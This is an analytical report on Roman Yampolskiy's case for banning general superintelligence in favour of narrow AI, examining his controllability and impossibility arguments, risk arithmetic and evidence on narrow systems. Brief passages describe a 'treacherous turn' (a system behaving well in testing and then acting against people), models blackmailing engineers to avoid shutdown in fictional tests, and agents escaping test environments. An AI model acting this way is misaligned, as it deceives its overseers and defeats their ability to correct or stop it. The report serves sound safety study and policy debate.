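# Roman Yampolskiy's case for building narrow AI instead of general superintelligence

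## What Yampolskiy proposes and how the argument runs

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing harm. He argues that people should never build a general superintelligence, an AI system better than all humans in all domains, because they could never keep control of it. Instead, he proposes building narrow AI systems that each work on a single problem. His case draws on theoretical computer science, economics and the politics of an international ban.

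Yampolskiy gave his most concrete version of the proposal on September 1, 2026, in an interview with Nate Hagens for the podcast The Great Simplification. Developers would stop training models on all the data they can gather, and stop trying to make each model as capable as possible as soon as possible. Instead, they would train an advanced model to solve a single problem. His example is protein folding, the question of what shape a protein takes, which matters a great deal in medicine. A person would use the model to cure diseases, and it would not drive cars or play chess.

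In April he had described a similar approach on the interview show Triggernometry (2026), using breast cancer as the example. A model trained only on the relevant data would give doctors a tool for early detection. His reasoning seems to be that a model can't learn from scans alone how to write a computer virus or trick someone into revealing a password.

### The terms

A narrow AI system does one task or works in one domain, however well it performs there. Yampolskiy gives the example of a flight-scheduling program, whose makers can check that it never picks a departure date later than the arrival date. A general system, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do, or learn to do, tasks across the range of domains in which people work. Yampolskiy compares it to a drop-in employee who is helping within weeks of being added to a company's chat channel.

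Yampolskiy uses "superintelligent" to mean better than any human, and he applies the word to narrow systems as well as general ones. A chess program that beats the world champion, for example, is superintelligent at chess. He objects to systems that are both superintelligent and general, but not to narrow ones, and told Triggernometry that he would welcome a "superintelligent cancer curing AI".

Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on its role, not the range of its knowledge. A tool gives an output and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), an interview his university published on July 25, Yampolskiy uses the example of a hammer, which someone can use to build a house or kill a person. The person using it decides which. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A travel program that lists flights is a tool, while one that buys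 the ticket and rebooks when the plane is late is an agent.

Control means that people keep the final say over what a system does and can correct or stop it. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it looks for a safe place to stop, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at the gym because it has inferred that the passenger could use some exercise. The passenger may well be better off, but the car now has the final say, and Yampolskiy counts that as a loss of control even when the machine acts in the person's interest.

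These definitions give him two ways to separate what people should build from what they should not, by domain (narrow or general) and by role (tool or agent). He often treats the two as one, as when he told Hagens that he favours tools that are "narrow and helpful" and opposes "general super intelligent agents". But a narrow system can also be an agent. His examples of narrow AI in the Louisville interview are developing a drug and driving a car, and a self-driving car has only one job but acts without a person approving each turn of the wheel. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) discuss a hypothetical general system that is not an agent, an "Oracle AI", which would be a superintelligence that could only answer questions and not take practical action.

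The difference matters because each line guards against a different danger. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper that favours AI without agency, a predictor of protein structures probably lacks the general knowledge needed to escape human control. Narrow agents that aim to preserve themselves could still collude by pooling complementary skills. Yampolskiy's own 2020 paper includes an objection to relying on role, in an edited summary by Rob Bensinger of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group. The summary says that "tools, not agents" looks untenable as a plan and that the dichotomy "probably misleads more than it helps".

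The self-driving car example suggests that Yampolskiy would decide which systems to ban based on their domain. Role describes how he would like people to use the systems he would still allow. The protein-folding version of his proposal meets both criteria, so it is the easiest to defend but a poor guide to borderline cases.

### From confinement to a ban

Yampolskiy first looked for a way to have a superintelligence and survive it. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011), which he now dates to 2012, proposed a protocol for confining an AI system so that it could not exchange information with the outside world without permission. He hoped this would delay the harm "while allowing humanity to benefit from the superintelligence".

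One variant of the protocol permitted only "safe questions", those with a fixed set of possible answers that a human could verify unaided. Yampolskiy and Fox give the example of a scientist with two possible cures for cancer that would each take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the machine which to try first. A wrong answer would waste three years, but neither cure can be a trick because a human devised both, and an answer of one bit per option leaves little room for a hidden message.

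Even then, the two authors saw confinement as a stopgap. Their larger hope was a new branch of engineering for giving AI systems human-friendly values and proving that the systems keep those values under recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements. In an undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy* page, Yampolskiy writes that a superintelligence aligned with human values "would be the greatest invention ever made".

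The 2026 proposal seems to build on the idea of the safe question. In both, a person frames the problem before the AI works on it and decides what to do afterwards. Yampolskiy has replaced the confined superintelligence with a model limited to one subject. He told Hagens that it took him "almost a decade" to give up on controlling superintelligence, as he went through the tools that control would require and found each of them impossible.

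*On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists, but its recommendations are milder than Yampolskiy's present ones. He suggests investigating collections of powerful narrow systems, an approach called Comprehensive AI Services, and writes that people should consider "limited moratoriums" and "even partial bans on certain types of AI technology". He also asks for more safety research and more money for it, since people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. He observes that a collection of narrow systems "in combination may act as an AGI". That was part of the appeal in 2020, but a good enough collection would now look more like a way around a ban on general superintelligence.

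The proposal became more prominent in 2024, the year Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* came out. The Foresight Institute titled a podcast interview with him *The Case for Narrow AI*. In the Louisville interview that July, he said that nobody should develop general superintelligence until some company or scientist could prove that a safety mechanism would scale to any level of intelligence. The university's *Heading off catastrophe* (UofL News, October 2025) still described his position as a pause until developers have established controls, "if that ever occurs". Eleven months later he told Hagens: "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban."

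### A pause with a condition, or a ban for good

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy had already combined his 2024 and 2026 positions, which appear to contradict each other. Asked whether he supported a six-month pause or a complete halt, he replied that a pause should depend on capabilities, not time: "Pause until you can do X, Y, Z." If he is right that nobody can ever do those things, the pause "becomes a permanent ban", but if he is wrong, developers may go ahead as soon as they have the safety capabilities. Pressed on what X, Y and Z were, he listed a full explanation of how the system works, prediction of its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, some workable form of control, verification, and unambiguous communication.

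So Yampolskiy's permanent ban is the conditional ban combined with his belief that nobody will ever meet the condition. He still accepts the condition in principle. In the interview where he called for a permanent ban, he also told Hagens that it "would be wonderful" if the AI companies worked out how to control their systems, and that this would solve the whole problem.

The two versions therefore amount to the same policy only for people who share his certainty. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance that superintelligence can be controlled has good reason to support the conditional ban but little reason to support a permanent one. The public statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, from October 2025, calls for a conditional ban, which would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific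 consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

A conditional ban also puts the burden of proof on developers, where Yampolskiy has always said it belongs, because they have to show that control is possible. To justify a permanent ban, someone would have to show that control is impossible, which is much harder.

In 2020 Yampolskiy argued that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. If he is right, developers could never supply the proof he asked for in the Louisville interview, and his conditional ban was permanent from the start. A regulator who wanted a condition developers could in principle meet would have to accept something weaker than proof.

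### The five premises

This report reconstructs the argument behind the proposal as five numbered premises, drawn from a paper and interviews that span 2020 to 2026. *Why They Disagree* (2025) took the same approach, reducing the views of public figures on AI risk to numbered premises.

1. People cannot keep a general superintelligence under control indefinitely. In the words of Yampolskiy's 2020 paper, "Less intelligent agents (people), can't permanently control more intelligent agents".
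2. Losing control could be irreversible and fatal to everyone, so partial safety is not enough. If such a system makes one mistake, he told Triggernometry, "it could be the last one".
3. People can control narrow systems. These "represent a finite space of choices", he wrote in 2020, so that at least in theory their makers can guard against every bad one.
4. Narrow systems give most of the benefits. "We can get most of the benefits we want from narrow AI", he said in the UofL News interview.
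5. People can stop building general superintelligence and go on building narrow AI. "Not doing things is very easy", he told The Great Simplification.

Yampolskiy tends to combine the first two premises. His favourite image is the "perpetual safety machine", which, like a perpetual motion machine, would have to run forever, through every upgrade and attack, without a single slip. *Why They Disagree* treats this as one premise. But it contains two claims, that slips are bound to happen and that one slip is enough to end everything, and a critic can accept the first while denying the second. All software fails sooner or later, and people mostly repair it and carry on. The second premise needs a reason why they could not do so with a superintelligence, and it does not follow from the first. In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy allows that loss of control need not mean extinction, only that humans are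 no longer in charge. He also agreed with the hosts of Triggernometry that a superintelligence might keep people as well-treated pets, which he ranks among the better outcomes. The premise requires only that a slip could be fatal, and how strongly that supports his case depends on how likely the fatal outcome is.

Yampolskiy concludes that people should stop building general superintelligence and build narrow AI instead, and it takes all five premises to reach both parts of that conclusion. If the first premise is false, people could have a general superintelligence and keep control of it, and the right policy would be to find out how. If the second is false, they could build it imperfectly and correct the errors as they appeared, as they have done with cars and aircraft.

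Without the third premise, narrow AI would have the same fault as general superintelligence, and the argument would count against all advanced AI. The fourth premise determines how much people would give up by banning superintelligence. Someone certain of the first two premises would give up anything to avoid extinction. Most people are not certain, so it matters a good deal to them whether a ban means losing a little convenience or the cure for most diseases.

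The proposal needs the fifth premise to work as a policy. If only cautious developers stop, someone else will build general superintelligence, and on Yampolskiy's account it makes no difference who does. The premise also assumes that narrow and general work can be kept separate, so that building superhuman narrow systems does not gradually lead to building a general one. Yampolskiy has been less confident about this premise than his remark to Hagens suggests. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that once a desktop computer is powerful enough to train such a model, "regulation will not help".

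## Whether general superintelligence can be controlled

Yampolskiy's first two premises are that people cannot keep a general superintelligence under control and that losing control could be fatal. He argues for the first mainly in his 2020 paper on controllability, where he defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and tries to prove that it has no solution.

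Yampolskiy studies only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Computer scientists often work this way because a method that solves the hardest version of a problem will also solve easier ones. But even if nobody can control the hardest kind of system, people may still be able to control easier kinds, which Yampolskiy leaves for future work. One easier case is a general superintelligence whose makers freeze it after training so that it never rewrites itself. His proposal would ban that system too. He replies that technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case.

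Yampolskiy also sets a strict standard, aiming to show that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty" under any of the four kinds of control in his car example (explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated). Showing this is much easier than showing that control will probably fail.

### Orders and wishes

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control, in which the machine follows orders literally, using a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". If someone gives the machine the order "Disobey!", it would have to disobey in order to obey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. He concludes that the machine is out of control either way.

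But a voice-controlled lamp can't obey that order either, and its owner can still switch it off. Since the paradox applies to any machine that takes orders, however simple, it shows only that "obeys every possible order" is a poor definition of control, not that intelligence makes machines harder to control.

He has a stronger case against delegated control, in which the machine decides what is good for people. He argues against a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an AI should carry out the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that this would put a hypothetical future humanity in charge, whose values people today might reject. He also argues that an ideal adviser would be of little use unless its values differed from ours. This second argument fails, because a doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still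 be useful by knowing more medicine, but the first still holds.

Implicit and aligned control fall between these extremes, and Yampolskiy says each trades some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. He allows that a system at a good balance point could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". So his case against these two kinds of control depends on whether a limited risk is acceptable, which is the subject of the second premise.

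### Predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy first argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can predict every decision a superintelligence makes. A person who could do so would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This shows little about whether a system can be controlled, because control mostly requires predicting outcomes, not each action. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of a champion-level program, or they would play as well as it does, but they can still predict that it will win. The 2019 paper itself quotes a remark about this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Similarly, a passenger doesn't need to know each turn a self-driving car will make, as long as it gets to the right address and stops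 when told.

The chess example is less comforting for the human player, because the predictable outcome is that the human loses. People can forecast this result because they know the program's goal. To make a similar forecast about a superintelligence, they would need to know its goals and know that those goals will last. The proof doesn't show that they can't know this.

Unpredictability makes testing harder. Yampolskiy told Hagens on The Great Simplification that the makers of a flight scheduler can list the cases to check, but nobody can list them for a machine that invents new physics.

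### Why no program can check every program for harm

The most rigorous argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the "halting problem" is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt or run forever.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derive a similar result about harm:

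1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, called Harm. Given any program and its input, it correctly reports whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that does harm people.
3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts, and only if T halts.
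4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Its answer about harm also reveals whether T halts.
5. This works for every T and every I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. A guard that lets the machine act only when it will do no harm would then need the same impossible checker. They accept that an approximate guard is possible, with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

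The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied that February with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that the theorem is about a procedure that works for all programs, while engineers only need to understand the one they are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to verify. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also avoid the extra assumption by building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such limits would make a system useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, but they gave no proof.

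Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe how developers could build a verifiable system. They would start with a finite set of parts that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way without needing a program that can check every possible AI. The 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explains why halting matters. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation and stops, so in theory someone could check its output for every possible input. But an input of L bits would require 2 to the power L checks, and for 300 bits that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The preprint therefore suggests a "judge" program that inspects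 each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default.

Putting a network in a loop, as developers do to make an agent, removes the guarantee that it halts unless they also limit the number of steps. Someone also has to write the judge. This is simple if the judge only checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but a judge that recognises harm to people would have to contain much of what people mean by harm. Melo and colleagues say that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

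Self-improvement makes verification harder. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system. But he proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, and he calls such a system narrow. Under the usual definition, however, a system that no longer changes is still general if it does every kind of human work. His theorem also concerns self-modifying systems in general, so it doesn't rule out certifying a particular one that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions a loss of generality, but whether the loss would be large in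 practice is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle.

In 2020 Yampolskiy had already noted that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs", and he agreed that in theory people could design an AI to be safe, but he doubted that they would. About 10,000 people attended a leading machine-learning conference, he wrote, and perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop. Even if each safety researcher were ten times as productive as each of the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves about 91% for an "arbitrary" one. This is a forecast of who will build general AI first, based on a rough head count, and it has no bearing on whether controlling it is impossible. A system built by people who neglect safety is also not arbitrary in the theorem's sense, because it is one particular program that someone could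 study.

Yampolskiy gave a better answer on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. Developers no longer write an AI's behaviour line by line. They give a model data and computing power and then find out what it can do, which he compares to watering a plant. This explains why nobody can now verify a leading model the way engineers verify a small program. It is a serious practical objection, but it would no longer hold if developers found another way to build general systems or learned to interpret the ones they train.

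### The perpetual safety machine in numbers

Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine" argument is that a system with some chance of failing each year will eventually fail if it has to run forever. This argument doesn't depend on a theorem about programs.

Suppose people face a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year. Their chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a yearly risk of 0.01%, it is about 99%. But if either risk stays constant, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Even at 0.01% a year, the chance of survival drops to about 37% after 10,000 years.

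The result can change if the risk falls over time. If the risks in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, each below 1, the chance of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. This is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number.

| Yearly risk of fatal failure | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
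| 0.01% every year | 99% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving each year | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 0 |

In the third case the risks add up to only 2%, so a machine that is never perfectly safe can still have a good chance of never failing. In the last case the sum of the risks grows without limit, so the machine is certain to fail eventually. But its chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ years to fall to one half, and few people would base a policy on such a distant risk.

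Yampolskiy therefore has to show that the risk does not fall, or that it falls too slowly to keep the total small over a period people care about. He argues that systems keep gaining abilities, hostile people keep attacking them, and each safety patch can add new weaknesses. He told Fridman that defenders can keep up "for a while", until the gap in intelligence becomes too big. But the risk could also fall, because developers learn from failures and could stop changing a system once it works well. He has given no measurement or model of how these effects balance. The comparison with perpetual motion makes this omission easy to miss. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a similar law that keeps the risk from an AI system above some minimum.

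Yampolskiy's paper quotes Yudkowsky's description of the missing proof, which would show that no AI can keep its goals stable with "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". That is close to the condition on the sum of the risks. The impossibility results that Yampolskiy collects show that the risk is above zero, but not that the sum must be large.

He also argues from the number of decisions a system would make. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for 100 years will make about 3 × 10¹⁸. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average chance of a fatal error per decision would have to be under about 3 in 10²¹, which no test could confirm. But this treats each decision as an independent chance of a fatal error. Most decisions couldn't kill anyone, and one flaw in a system's goals might affect millions of decisions or none, so the number of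 decisions is a poor guide to the danger.

### Why there might be no second chance

The yearly risk of extinction depends on how often the system slips and how likely each slip is to kill everyone. With ten slips a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance per slip, the yearly risk is about 1%. If the chance per slip is one in a million, the yearly risk falls to 0.001%, and humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving a century.

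Yampolskiy expects mistakes to be fatal mainly because the damage grows with a system's abilities. A bank can issue a new card after an account is hacked, but, as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "We're not going to get a new credit card, new humanity." He told Hagens that people have never managed to make a human completely safe either. They can manage the danger because humans are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one dangerous person. A much smarter machine would end that balance. It might also behave well during testing and spend years gathering resources and making backups before acting against people, which researchers call a "treacherous turn".

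Fridman objected that AI improves gradually, so smaller accidents should give people warning and time to prepare. Yampolskiy answered that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may already be dangerous. He also compared small accidents to a vaccine. He expects that if one killed 12 people, the public would conclude that such accidents are survivable, and development would continue.

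These are good reasons to worry about one kind of failure, in which a capable system has goals that conflict with people's and hides them. Many slips would be different. If a system makes a bad engineering mistake but still accepts correction, people can repair the damage, as they do with other technology. The second premise is plausible in the form Yampolskiy needs, since a slip could be fatal, but nobody knows how often one would be.

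### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy thinks that anyone who says control is possible has to prove it. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and that nobody has done this for the control problem.

Yampolskiy's own paper contains two good replies to the claim that control is impossible. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and that "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observes that people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of impossibility unless they lead to a proof. He adds that a proof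 would be useful because it would help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

Both replies count against the claim that control is impossible. They are weaker against Yampolskiy's demand that developers show a system is safe before they build it. As he told Fridman, carmakers and drug companies already have to do this. A company that wants to put everyone's life at risk should have to justify doing so, even if no one can prove that it will fail.

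Yampolskiy rejects for superintelligence the standard that regulators apply to drugs, which they approve despite known side effects when trials show that the benefits are worth it. When extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and he told Fridman that people need to be "a hundred percent" safe indefinitely. But partial safety matters a great deal even when there is no second chance. Cutting a constant yearly risk from 1% to 0.01% raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 99%. No policy could meet his standard, not even a permanent ban, because there is always some chance that someone will break it. A regulator could instead set a very low limit on the total risk and refuse permission until a developer shows that its system is below the limit. No developer can show that today, so for now the regulator would refuse permission, as it would under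 his standard.

### The 99% figure and the evidence from 2026

Yampolskiy is famous for putting the chance of human extinction from AI above 99%. When Hagens asked in September 2026 whether he had changed that number, he replied that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He explained that a person asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine would say zero, and that the nines in his figure don't correspond to any property of a model.

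The figure is not a measured estimate, and averaging it with forecasts from people who weigh evidence for and against makes little sense. It is only as strong as the impossibility argument, and it assumes both that someone builds a general superintelligence and that losing control of it leads to extinction. Yampolskiy told Hagens that after control is lost it is "a question of time" before the system does something with us, but he also says the outcome need not be extinction.

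Recent evidence on how well developers can shape AI behaviour is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score there, but not in separate audits. AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped their test environments. Yampolskiy told Hagens that this confirmed a prediction he published in 2012.

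The escapes show that present methods of confinement fail, as Yampolskiy said they would, but not that every future method will. The training results can't refute him, because today's models behaving well on a finite set of tests doesn't guarantee that a much smarter system will. Such evidence is more useful for judging how the risk changes over time. The yearly risk could fall quickly enough to keep the total small if safety training carries over to new situations better with each generation of models. If it keeps working only in situations close to the training examples, the risk will probably rise as systems take on work that nobody has tested them for.

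## Whether narrow AI is controllable and useful enough

Even if nobody can control a general superintelligence, Yampolskiy's proposal still depends on his third premise, that people can control narrow systems, and his fourth, that such systems would give most of the benefits. He has written far less about these two premises than about the impossibility of controlling superintelligence.

### A finite number of choices

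In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy argues that a narrow system has a finite number of choices to make, so in theory its makers could guard against every bad one. Hackers also have a finite number of ways to attack it. He compares making a general system safe, when it can meet an unlimited range of situations, to writing "a fixed set of rules for an infinite set of problems".

His clearest example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, possible boards. A laptop can check the program's reply to each in moments.

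The flight scheduler Yampolskiy described on The Great Simplification has to handle more combinations of airports, dates and connections than anyone could list. Its makers can still rule out a whole class of errors with one rule about dates. The number of itineraries hardly matters because people know what a bad one looks like.

Protein folding, his main example of what to build, has neither advantage. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A chain of 300, a fairly ordinary length, has 20^300 possible sequences, or about 10^390. A billion computers each checking a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. The number of sequences is finite but far too large to check one by one, and no simple rule identifies the wrong structures.

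General systems also have a finite number of inputs. A language model that reads at most a million words at a time, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has roughly 10^5,000,000 possible inputs. Yampolskiy's reason therefore applies to general models as well as narrow ones, unless by "finite" he means "few enough to check", in which case it applies to little beyond board games.

A protein model seems safe for other reasons. Its output is a list of positions for the atoms in a molecule, which can't persuade anyone and has no effect until a person acts on it. If the list is wrong, a chemist who relies on it will probably lose some months before an experiment exposes the mistake. Yampolskiy's early work on confinement applied much the same logic to "safe questions", whose answers people could check without trusting the machine. The narrow domain also helps, because a model trained only on proteins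 has no information about people that it could use to deceive them.

The third premise therefore holds for a protein model, but mainly because its output is limited and a person tests it. That protection would disappear if a laboratory sent the model's predictions straight to machines that make the molecules.

### A system that only writes programs

A harder case is a system that programs better than any human and can do nothing else. It is as narrow as a chess program, but the software it writes can do anything a computer can do, including train a general AI.

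Yampolskiy expects general superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could start in 2027. He said on The Great Simplification podcast that the leading labs have in effect created a junior machine-learning researcher, which can write code, run experiments and choose the settings for a new model.

The protections that work for the protein model mostly fail here. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can check every possible program for harm. A person could review the code, but the better the system became, the less of its work the reviewer would understand. The reviewer could instead ask for a computer-checked proof that each program meets a written specification. This works well for a program that sorts a list, but nobody knows how to write a specification that guarantees a training run won't produce a dangerous model.

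A defender of the proposal could reply that no narrow system could be a superhuman programmer, because programmers have to understand what their software is for. Writing software for hospitals, for example, requires knowing how hospitals work. A superhuman programmer would therefore need general knowledge, and the ban would cover it. This is plausible for most software, but less so for the code that trains AI models, which depends mainly on mathematics and knowledge of computers.

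So the proposal has to forbid at least some systems that are narrow by domain. Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that people should set clear boundaries between controllable and uncontrollable systems, but he left this for future work. One option is to classify systems by what their output can do, which would allow systems that produce protein structures and forbid those that write code for training AI. Regulators would then have to distinguish that code from ordinary software, or give up using AI to write software, which is one of its most useful applications.

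### Opaque networks and harmful users

Yampolskiy's paper contains an objection to his third premise. He writes that if a system isn't algorithmic, "like a neural network", then "by definition you don't control it". People can read the source code of a noughts-and-crosses program, but leading protein-folding models are neural networks. He said on The Great Simplification that a network is essentially a large matrix of numbers, and that studying one cell reveals little about the whole. The same is true of a network trained on proteins, so the claim in his paper, taken literally, implies that people don't control his favourite example of a safe system.

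The line is too strong, because people don't need to know how a tool reached an answer if they can test the answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see what it did. Opacity is more dangerous in a system that might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. A general agent could learn to recognise a test, but a protein model has no obvious way to do so and no goal that doing so would serve.

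Misuse is a different problem, because narrow tools can hurt people even when they work exactly as intended. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) found that software for discovering medicines can also be used to propose toxic chemicals. Yampolskiy finds some consolation in the fact that malicious people couldn't fully exploit uncontrollable AI either. That consolation doesn't apply to a controllable tool, which malicious people could use as reliably as anyone else.

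Still, a person decides how to use the tool, so society can rely on its usual defences against dangerous people, such as restricting who gets the software and who can buy the ingredients. These defences may be good enough for a tool that helps someone poison a few people, but not for one that helps them start a pandemic. Yampolskiy seems to accept this. On The Great Simplification he gave two general rules for technology: don't create something you don't control, and don't create something that could wipe out large numbers of people. The second rule would forbid some narrow systems even if people controlled them perfectly.

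### Whether a narrow skill can be learned alone

The proposal also assumes that developers can build a powerful system for one task by training it only on that task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this assumption on small neural networks in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, so he had little reason to make narrow AI look difficult.

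The networks read strings of 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1, along with four switches. Each switch stood for the simple skill of telling whether four particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. With all four switches on, the network had to do the same for all 16 of those bits together, which is much harder. The networks had to learn for themselves which bits mattered.

When the training data included the simple skills as well as the hard one, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard skill within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. When the data covered only the hard skill, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples. This may be because there are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already has the four simple skills only needs to combine their four answers.

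If real skills build on one another like this, a model trained only on breast scans might never learn something it would have picked up from other medical images. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Developers may have to find out task by task how broad a narrow system's training data needs to be.

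Another approach is to train a general network and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered least to a chosen skill and then briefly retrained the network on that skill. In the bit-string networks, the unwanted skill often survived because it shared neurons with the wanted one. They had more success when they first trained the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. After that, they could not recover the unwanted skill.

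They also cut down a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping only its ability to recognise even ones, and a small language model from Meta, keeping only its ability to predict Python code. Producing a network of a given size this way generally took less data than training a new one from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But in the language model, removing neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as removing those that seemed least relevant. This suggests that the model had no separate set of "Python neurons".

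The researchers did not test whether the reduced digit and language models had lost their other skills. That is the main question for Yampolskiy's proposal, because a Python model that kept its other abilities would be smaller but not narrow. The method also requires training a general model first. Developers could reduce existing general models, but Yampolskiy's proposal would stop them from training stronger ones.

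### What narrow and general systems have delivered

In 2024 Yampolskiy said that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits people want. In September 2026 he said on The Great Simplification that it could provide "all the economic and knowledge benefits". But his 2020 paper says that "restricted intelligence can't outperform", which seems to contradict both claims.

The statements are compatible if the 2020 line is about performance across all domains. A program restricted to chess can beat every human at the game but can't do anything else. The same paper expresses the hope that a collection of narrow systems could remain superhuman "in certain domains", so Yampolskiy can't have meant that restricted systems never excel. Whether a narrow system is best for a particular job is a separate question, and the answer has changed over time.

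In a 2021 debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that AI had met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with much less generality than people had expected. But in 2025, Michaud and colleagues wrote that the most competent system in any domain was a general one. Developers who wanted a specialised model typically took a general one and trained it further.

Protein folding is an important exception. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of hundreds of millions of proteins. Determining just one could once take a researcher's whole doctorate. Later systems do more but are still specialised. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules, and Boltz-2 (2025) estimates how tightly a drug will bind to its target.

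Specialised AI has also produced a promising drug. Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that it had given rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The company used one set of models to choose the target protein and another to design the molecule. These models are broader than a protein-folding model, because they draw on genetic data and scientific papers as well as chemistry, but they were built for drug discovery. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the same announcement.

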